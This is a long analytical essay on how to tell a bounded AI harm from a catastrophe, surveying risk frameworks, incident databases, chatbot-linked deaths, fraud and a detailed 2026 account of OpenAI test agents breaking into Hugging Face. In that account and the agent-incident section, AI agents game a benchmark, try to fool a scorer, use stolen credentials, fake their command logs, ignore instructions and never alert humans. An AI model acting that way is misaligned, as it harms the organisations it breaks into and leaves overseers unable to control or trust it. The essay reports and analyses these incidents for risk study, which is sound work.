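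Scope and severity describe the result of an event but not how it came about. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, looks at three parts of that process: which critical systems the event damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why prevention and mitigation fail. In the CrowdStrike case, the damaged systems included hospital records and airline operations, and the company's own update channel spread the error worldwide. Prevention failed, but mitigation mostly succeeded.

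Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide extinction into three stages. An event has to start (origin), reach global scale (scaling), and then kill everyone (endgame). The corresponding defences are prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of each stage, given that the one before has happened. If a dangerous event has a 1-in-10 chance of starting, a 1-in-10 chance of then going global, and a 1-in-100 chance of then killing everyone, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of the three chances halves the overall chance.

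This makes strong defences at any stage very valuable, but it is easy to set the later probabilities too low. An event that goes global because it has disabled the responders has probably also weakened people's ability to survive it. The 1 in 100 therefore has to be the chance for that kind of event, not for an average one. The CrowdStrike failure got through origin and a good part of scaling within 78 minutes, but there is no plausible way for crashed office computers to kill everyone.

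### Scales for loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar scale for AI systems that slip out of human control, grading events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further damage and to interrupt the harmful process already under way. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage already done.

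They define three grades. A *deviation* is a small harm that people can easily contain, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to change anything. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, as extinction would. The middle grade is far wider than "bounded harm" as used here. It runs from $1.4 billion in damage to just short of existential catastrophe, so it includes wars and engineered pandemics that nearly everyone would call catastrophes.

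The $1.4 billion comes from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that for inflation. They then went through 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the cost. Eight of these fell in the middle grade and four ended in extinction. To plot a scenario that costs D dollars, they used a logarithmic score:

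score = 100 × log₁₀(D) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event costing $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion line is at 62, and the cheapest scenario, which costs about $30 billion, scores 71.

Measuring persistence separately from severity is the right idea, but the graph uses the same dollar estimate for both, because the scenarios gave too little detail about how long anything would take to stop. The paper acknowledges this and argues that longer events generally cost more. Still, the graph can't distinguish a harm that is expensive and brief from one that is expensive and lasting. If an AI agent had sent out CrowdStrike's faulty update, the $5.4 billion loss would score 66 on both axes, above the line, even though it took 78 minutes to stop the update.

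They also infer from the lack of low-damage scenarios that "loss of control" doesn't cover today's AI mishaps. That is a reasonable way to use the term, but the lack of such scenarios is weak evidence for it, because people who write disaster scenarios naturally write about big disasters.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, grades the warning signs instead. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

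- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without authorization
- pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The warning level depends on where people see these behaviours, how often, and in what combinations.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours |
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests |
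| 2 | Isolated or sporadic incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more behaviours in one system, or signs that they grow with capability |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
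| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

IST also identifies a point after which people can't return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. It warns that, by Level 4, the systems may already be widely used and may act faster than people can respond.

IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) put that summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, at Level 2. The case that worried IST most came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. IST counted three of its seven behaviours in this case: acquiring resources without authorization, deception and manipulation.

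Level 2 looks low by IST's own table. Level 4 arguably requires all its conditions together, including measurable harm, and the UK institute found no evidence of such harm. But two behaviours in one system seem to be enough for Level 3. IST says it chose Level 2 because the incidents had moved from tests into the real world and had one behaviour in common. It doesn't explain why the combination of behaviours in the UK case didn't raise the rating. The scale's wording leaves a lot to judgment, so a Level 2 from IST is better read as an informed opinion than a measurement.

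The two scales also measure different things. An agent that sent out a faulty update by mistake, without showing any of the seven behaviours, could cost billions and leave IST's level at 0. The agent in the UK test did no known harm, but its behaviour was a better warning of what agents might do later.

### Five tests, and where they conflict

These sources suggest five questions to ask about a large harm, whatever its cost. The table gives answers for the CrowdStrike failure and for a pandemic of a new, easily transmitted disease.

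| Test | CrowdStrike failure | Self-spreading pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm stop by itself? | Crashed machines needed repair, but new crashes ended soon after the company withdrew the update | Not until enough people are immune |
| Does it spread? | Not from one machine to another, though delays spread from business to business | Yes, and each case can cause several more |
| Can outsiders help? | Yes, because most organizations still had working computers | Less and less as it reaches more places |
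| Can people undo it? | Mostly, within days | Not the deaths, though societies can recover |
| Can the cause strike again at once? | Not the same update | Yes, in new waves or variants |

In all five, the outcome depends on whether people can repair damage faster than it arrives. CrowdStrike's update stopped breaking machines after a little over an hour. Every repair from then on made the problem smaller, so even very slow technicians would have finished eventually. Suppose instead that each person with a new disease infects two others within five days. One case leads to 64 new ones in the sixth round of infection, after a month, and to about 4,000 in the twelfth, after two months. Nurses catch the disease too, so fewer of them can treat patients. A harm is bounded when repair can get ahead of the damage and stay ahead, and it becomes much more dangerous when the damage also harms the people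 doing the repairs.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes several of the same ideas. Its criteria for systemic risks include high speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal, as listed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). Speed isn't one of the five tests because it matters mainly in relation to the response. For example, an attack that takes a month is fast if the repairs take a year.

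The tests can give conflicting results. The 1918 influenza ended without a cure, and the societies it struck recovered, so on two of the tests it looks more like a bounded harm. But it killed at least 50 million people, and calling that a bounded harm would be absurd, so size still counts. The tests are most useful for events like the $12 billion cyberattack, which falls between the low and high thresholds.

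Hurricane Katrina was a catastrophe for New Orleans but a bounded harm for the United States. The storm passed, it couldn't spread from city to city like a disease, and help came from the rest of the country. Anyone applying the tests therefore has to say which community they mean, and for claims about AI and the world, that community is the whole world.

Some of these tests matter more than others, so it isn't enough to count how many a harm fails. A stable worldwide dictatorship might spread no further and happen only once, but if nobody could ever undo it, that alone would make it an existential catastrophe. Contagion is less decisive, since people tolerate the common cold even though it spreads easily and comes back every year.

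The tests also need care when applied to cyberattacks. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update because it controlled the only source. If criminals hold copies of a malicious program, or of an open-weight model that can write new ones, cleaning the victims' computers does not remove the cause. Two attacks that cost the same on the first day could therefore have done very different amounts of damage by the end of the month.

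### Harm that builds up slowly

The harms so far have all begun on a particular day, but some researchers worry more about a catastrophe with no starting date. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a very powerful AI system fairly suddenly takes over or kills everyone. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, none of which comes close to ending civilization on its own.

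She argues, roughly, that AI contributes to manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms weaken economic, political and military systems that depend on one another. Each system can still withstand some shocks, but it has less spare capacity and gets less support from the others. Eventually, in her account, the systems pass a critical point, or a shock hits that they could once have absorbed, and they collapse in a way that people can't reverse. Most of the damage would have happened before the final shock, though historians might blame that shock for the collapse.

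In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a related argument. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, which will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, and lower wages or higher unemployment.

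Besides size, what separates a catastrophe from a large mess is mainly how the harms interact. Suppose that in one year disinformation alone would kill 1,000 people in a country by putting them off medical care, and an epidemic alone would kill 10,000. If the disinformation also persuades half the population to refuse a vaccine during the epidemic, the toll might be 50,000 instead of 11,000. Interactions can also reduce harm. A country that has just been through a serious cyberattack may be better prepared for the next one.

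Bales's argument is interesting because it assumes so little about AI. He supposes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has insatiable aims. He thinks things could still go terribly wrong. But he claims only that such an outcome is plausible enough to deserve study, and he sets aside AI's benefits, including better defence against cyberattacks. His argument is therefore a reason to study how harms combine, but it doesn't support any particular probability of catastrophe.

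*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that wouldn't require many separate harms. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Competition drives the slow handover of work to AI described earlier, because institutions that refuse fall behind.

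As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages needs its citizens to be healthy and educated. If most of that revenue came from a few AI companies instead, the government would have less reason to care, much as some oil-rich governments have been able to neglect their populations. People could still vote and go to court, but they would have less to bargain with. Companies that profit from automation could also spend the money on political influence, winning laws that allow more automation and so more profit. Eventually people might be unable to change course, even though every AI system had done what its owner asked.

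That would do badly on the five tests. Competition keeps the process going and spreads it across borders as countries try to keep up with one another. There might be no unaffected outsiders to help, and undoing it becomes harder as people lose their skills and influence. The one advantage is that people would have years to respond, far more than in a cyberattack or a pandemic, though there would be no single day when they had to.

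Most of the measures described so far, including California's single-incident rule, would miss a gradual loss of control. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their grading because it is too uncertain, but they warn that loss of control could be a "creeping problem" with no identifiable starting point. IST likewise thinks that models may build up influence gradually. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

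### Do societies adapt?

One reply is that people notice chronic harms and act on them. Deaths per mile driven on American roads have fallen by more than 90% since the 1920s, through seat belts, better roads, drunk-driving laws and safer cars. Nobody planned all of this at the start. People counted the deaths, and voters, courts and insurers pushed for changes. The same may be happening with AI, since families are already suing over harm from chatbots.

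A society that has dealt with a hundred minor AI failures may also be safer than one that has had none, because it has learned what goes wrong. And some harms turn out smaller than people feared. Writing in early 2025, Bales himself notes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. If change stays slow enough for people to follow, as he assumes, they should have time to build better defences.

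Societies have lived with crime, pollution, corruption and disease for centuries, and these have often become less deadly. This history is a strong reply to the idea that small harms must add up to a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts collapse has to explain why AI's harms would accumulate faster than people repair them. Kasirzadeh and Bales describe how that could happen, but neither shows that it is happening now.

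The reply is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because adaptation depends on people having the power to insist on it. Drivers and their families could vote, sue and refuse to buy dangerous cars. If AI reduces people's economic and political influence, it also weakens their means of correcting the problem. The disagreement is about whether AI's harms reduce people's ability to correct them. History gives some reassurance about harms that leave this ability intact, but much less about harms that reduce it, because no earlier technology could take over so much of the work that gave people influence.

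A rising number of AI incidents wouldn't by itself show that a catastrophe is near, since incidents can rise simply because more people use AI, just as more driving leads to more crashes. It would be more telling if comparable failures took longer to repair each year, or if a known fault kept causing harm after everyone had agreed on the remedy. Another bad sign would be organizations trying and failing to take work back from AI. The clearest evidence of disempowerment would be large majorities repeatedly voting for limits on AI that governments then couldn't enforce.

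Much of this can be measured, but only if someone monitors it. Tully and colleagues knew of no public body or trade association in the United States able to monitor the health of hospitals' computer systems in near-real time. They also say that hospitals are often badly prepared to work without those systems, and that doing so makes medical errors more likely. A hospital could measure how dependent it has become on its AI tools by switching them off for one day each year, with extra staff on hand. Results that kept getting worse from year to year would mean that the hospital wasn't adapting.

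## How much harm have AI systems done so far?

The nearest thing to such monitoring for AI as a whole is a handful of public databases, built mostly from news reports. The best known, the AI Incident Database, numbers each event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and has since reached at least 1,783. The database's *Chatbot developers* list gives that number to an entry about a 15-year-old boy's death in Lebanon.

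Other totals vary widely because they count different things. In March 2026 the same database held 5,499 reports but only 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), since several newspapers often cover one event. The OECD's monitor listed about 17,629 incidents in September, but that figure includes hazards and many duplicates. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three actual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

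### How severe the recorded incidents are

Researchers at MIT have so far classified about 1,600 of the database's entries by type and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model reads the reports and grades the harm in ten categories, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to infrastructure. The grades run from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*). Simon Mylius, who built the tool, estimated from spot checks that for about 20% of incidents its grade may differ from a human's by one or two points (Mylius 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

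Very few incidents receive the highest harm grade. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents that MIT had classified by June 10, 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 had a grade of 1 and only 10 had a grade of 5. The classification tool errs often enough that some of the ten could be mistakes. A 5 is the top of the scale, but it doesn't show that an incident met any legal or scholarly threshold for a catastrophe.

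Direct damage to infrastructure and the environment had the lowest grades of all. Giudici and colleagues nevertheless put these two categories at the top of an index of concentration and suggest that both may deserve a closer look, though they warn that a high score doesn't by itself mean severe harm. These categories score high because nearly every incident in them has the lowest grade.

In an older set of 99 graded entries from the AI Incident Database, 6 were rated "severe". An incident could be rated severe if it killed or gravely injured a small number of people, or nearly did. Grey and Segerie likewise put the recorded incidents at the individual and local end of their range.

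All of these figures depend on what reporters notice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that databases favour sudden, alarming events that end up in court. Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event with a clear date. English-language news also dominates the sources. The figures depend on editors' choices too. The summer's new entries include a large group from Kosovo because Atherton searched for cases there, not because AI was unusually harmful there.

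Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. But incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD. Incident databases are good evidence that certain harms happen, but they don't reliably measure how often.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

The most serious common allegation is that a chatbot contributed to someone's death. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI; Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also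 faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

Even if each private suit concerned one death, the total would probably be well below 50, though the states' complaints may cover other deaths. Some cases involve violence against other people. Atherton lists allegations that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and that a pupil used it to plan a school stabbing in Finland that injured three people.

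A court may find that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, but the total number of such deaths is much harder to establish. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Based on the roughly 850 million weekly users it had that December, that is about 1.3 million people a week. Most of them were presumably in distress before they opened the app. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and many of them will have talked to a chatbot whether or not it made any difference. Some conversations also persuade people to get help, but the news doesn't cover those.

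Using OpenAI's figures and data on the number of users, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots in the United States encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which people raised the subject grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about a third even though their number rose.

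This estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and it counts bad replies rather than injuries. But it shows how, in the lawsuits, OpenAI could be right that its product became safer and the states could also be right that more people were at risk from it.

### Fraud, fake images and spying

Malicious use accounts for 567 of the 1,498 incidents in MIT's data, more than any other group, and the great majority of those are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Most known losses are small by the standards of catastrophe, though ruinous for the victims. A man in Somerset lost £140,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a faked video of a financial journalist. An older person in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a similar scam that used a fake Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose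 AI* (2025) describes one of the largest thefts, in which criminals took $25.6 million with the help of general-purpose AI. Atherton also lists a reportedly AI-powered platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

Nobody has a reliable total for the harm AI systems have done so far. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in 2024. If AI materially helped with 6% of that, the American total alone would be about $1 billion. That is plausible, but fraudsters don't report which tools they use or how often they fail, so Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them.

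Other harms are hard to measure in money. At its peak, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) graded this harm 3 on MIT's scale in several categories. They could not justify a 4 in any category, because the scale does not account well for humiliation and distress and has no way to add scores across categories.

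The state-linked campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 looked more like a step towards large-scale harm. The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, built a system around Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to speed up spying on about 30 targets in several countries, some of them critical national infrastructure. Anthropic said the attackers got into a small number of the targets before it detected the campaign and cut off their access.

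There are no reports of deaths or destroyed equipment. Nobody can take back a stolen document, but the harm was otherwise limited. The victims could still work, and the company that hosted the model could shut the accounts, which would not have been possible if the spies had run an open-weight model themselves.

### Agents that acted on their own

Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's data happened before a system's release. Many of the agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, the stage that the databases had covered least.

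OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. The last four involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them "critical", though it had taken months to discover or disclose them. It had published six others in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of those six, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally.

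Outsiders have sometimes been the first to report an incident. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki forum, and the company had not disclosed this when Reuters reported it (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both descriptions seem fair, because the damage was small but for about three months the people responsible for the portal could not check what had happened or fix the weakness. They would have been just as unprepared if the agent had done something worse.

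Anthropic's cases were similar. Veiga reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model broke into three organizations during tests. In April, an early version of Mythos had reportedly posted details of a security exploit on public websites during another test. In August, Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models. In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, testers had given the models internet access, on purpose or by accident. All three companies had removed safeguards to see what the models could do (ABC News), so the incidents are weaker evidence about the products people buy. The testing itself also deserves criticism, because a company that removes safeguards has even more reason to check whether a model can reach outside systems.

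Agents have misbehaved in ordinary use too. One tried to delete the emails of a Meta executive who works on alignment, despite her commands to stop. Another published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

The publicly known damage from these cases, including the attack on Hugging Face, is unauthorized access, exposed data, disruption and cleanup work. There are no known deaths, and no known losses near $1 billion. But the published cases are probably a small fraction of the total. By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes (Parekh, *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, 2026, citing Axios).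 Many of these may turn out to be trivial. However, a company can take months to find incidents that it then calls critical, so the absence of worse ones from the public record is only modestly reassuring.

### Has anything met California's threshold?

If the plaintiffs are right about causation, several chatbot cases would reach the level of harm in the EU's definition of a serious incident, for which one death is enough. California's threshold is much higher, at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

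| Event | Harm publicly known | Why it doesn't clearly meet SB 53's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths alleged in chatbot suits | Separate deaths, with the chatbot's role in dispute | No single incident with more than 50 casualties |
| The $25.6 million theft | $25.6 million | About a fortieth of the money threshold |
| The 2025 hacking campaign | Spying on some of about 30 targets | No known loss near $1 billion, and people directed it |
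| Agent incidents of 2026 | Break-ins, exposed data and disruption | No known casualties or loss near $1 billion |
| A US strike on an Iranian primary school, February 2026 | Deaths, with a reported role for AI targeting | Lawful federal activity is exempt, and the system may not be a frontier model |

The school strike is the most troubling entry. Atherton describes the targeting system only as purportedly AI-enabled, so it may not have used AI at all. The Israeli army has reportedly used AI systems called Lavender and The Gospel to identify targets in a war with a very high death toll. If a frontier model ever takes a similar role, it could contribute to thousands of deaths without coming under California's statute. A count of the harm AI has done should include deaths from AI targeting, whether or not the statute covers them. But we can't learn much about language models from those deaths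 unless a language model was involved.

No publicly known event involving a language model has clearly met the threshold. The chatbot deaths could come closest in number, but the words "single incident" are the main obstacle to counting them together. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot more likely to encourage suicidal users to kill themselves, and 60 people die over the next two months. A lawyer could argue that the update was the incident, but the more natural reading is that there were 60 incidents with one death each, far short of 50. Even if a court added the deaths together, it would still have to decide whether encouraging a suicide would be murder or assault if a person had done it.

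The rule makes sense because a running total of deaths would measure a product's popularity as much as its danger. With a billion users, 51 deaths is about one for every 20 million people, and almost any product that popular, including ladders and painkillers, would eventually pass that threshold. It would also be hard to date the catastrophe or decide which deaths to count. Fifty deaths in one afternoon require an emergency response, but the remedy for fifty deaths over several years is better product design, which the attorneys general are already seeking under other laws.

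Gomez and colleagues think the rule hides a danger. Ladder accidents mostly have separate causes, but one change to a model can alter its behaviour towards hundreds of millions of people overnight. European financial regulation already requires firms to add together computer failures that have the same root cause. When they tried a similar rule on ten AI incidents, psychological harm from chatbots and the Grok images both qualified for an international response, though neither would have qualified if each conversation or image had been counted separately.

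They also found a problem with their own approach, which is that chatbots constantly cause some harm, so an alarm based on the total would always be on. They propose copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses rise abnormally. This seems the better solution. California could keep "single incident" in its definition of a catastrophe and separately require developers to report any sharp rise in a known harm. In the example of the faulty update, that requirement might reveal the problem after the first few deaths. It would depend on data that only the developers have and on common definitions, which don't exist yet.

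### What a record without a catastrophe can show

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If no language model has caused a catastrophe by California's definition in the four years since, it is tempting to conclude that the risk must be low. Statisticians have a simple way to check how much a clean record proves. If events happen at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

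e^(−rn)

If events occur at a yearly rate r, the probability of seeing none in n years falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one event, so after n years without one, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate.

With no events in four years, the upper bound is 3/4, or 0.75 events a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in any given year is about 53%. Four years without an event are therefore enough to reject the claim that a catastrophe of this size was more likely than not every year, but hardly any weaker claim. Lowering the bound to 0.1 events a year would take 30 years without an event, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 300.

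The record can't exclude a rate of 0.75, but that doesn't mean the rate is anywhere near that high. Someone who thought in 2022 that the chance was 1% a year would have given four clean years a 96% chance, and has learned almost nothing from them. Someone who thought it was 50% a year would have given them a chance of about 6%, and should now lower that estimate.

Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower the upper bound on the rate of catastrophe. Suppose people have 10 billion conversations with AI each year, and 40 billion have passed without a catastrophe. The upper bound is then 3 in 40 billion per conversation, which at 10 billion conversations a year is again 0.75 catastrophes a year.

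The calculation also assumes that the four years are comparable, but they are not. The chatbots of early 2023 mostly answered questions, while the agents of 2026 can work for hours and hack into companies. Suppose the rate has doubled every year, from r in the first year to 8r in the fourth. The expected number of events over the four years is then 15r, and setting that equal to 3 gives an r of 0.2. The bound for the fifth year is 16r, or 3.2 events, so four years without a catastrophe would not rule out a chance of about 96% that one happens in the coming year.

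If only agents of the kind that appeared in 2026 could cause a catastrophe, there is less than a year of comparable experience, and the bound is above 3 events a year.

The rate could also have fallen. Safeguards improve, and the estimated drop in chatbots' bad responses about self-harm shows that a system can become safer per use while its abilities grow. If the same were true of the worst risks, the constant-rate bound would be too pessimistic. We can't tell which of these happened from a record with no catastrophes. The record is even less informative about extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that no extinction has occurred.

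More can be learned from near misses, events that did little damage but might have done much more under slightly different conditions. Aviation authorities investigate them for this reason. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had left its database exposed. Security researchers got in within three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. The harm was a 2 or a 3 on the five-point scale, but it could have been a 4 or a 5 if someone had exploited the weakness.

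## What did the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is the best-documented candidate for a near miss involving language models. OpenAI published a technical report on it on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Claims in both accounts about what the agents believed or wanted rest mainly on the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked.

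### From a faulty test to a break-in

The trouble began during training in May, in a service that supplied OpenAI's agents with software. An agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this later that month. On June 26, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day and staff traced it to the test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7.

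The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many of these may be impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task asked for help on a new message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In the end, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

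Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI had not set one up and they could have submitted the flags and passed. One agent's assignments reached a large share of the others. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the rest could learn from the results.

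The agents' search for clues about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On July 10, an agent found working login credentials that users had left exposed online, and on July 11 the agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 servers and went from initial access to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

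### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions, and Hugging Face's engineers reached a similar view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra says she had assumed the same before the investigation. She and her colleagues found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly aimed to learn how the scorer worked and about 30% mainly aimed to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most showed some interest in both, so the accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The difference still matters because an agent looking for ways to hide its cheating is more worrying than one that copies an answer.

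Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents did rule out some actions. When one asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Another agent decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

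### The damage, and who noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company found its published software clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later, fuller account, which covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. They also copied four of the company's private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face had to replace credentials and rebuild machines.

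OpenAI was much slower to notice. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alarm at OpenAI detected agents breaking into the company's own systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials. On July 20, nine days after the Hugging Face break-in, they realized that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

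### How far the evidence goes

The attack happened under unusual conditions, during a hacking test with the safety filters switched off. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public with its filters on.

The outside investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agreed questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the break-in went. They also left out the question that matters most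 for deciding whether this was a near miss, which is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The records were imperfect. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had faked the record of some commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their figures for how many agents joined the attack are therefore more reliable than their finding that agents seldom tried to deceive humans.

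### Was it a near miss?

Safety engineers judge an event by what it did and by how little prevented something worse. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0 to 7. An event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if a power plant had no safety provisions left, as happened after a fire at Vandellòs in Spain in 1989. The loss of safety provisions alone can't raise an event above level 3, so a near miss never ranks as high as a major accident. Some airlines grade events by asking what the most credible accident could have been and how effective the remaining barriers were.

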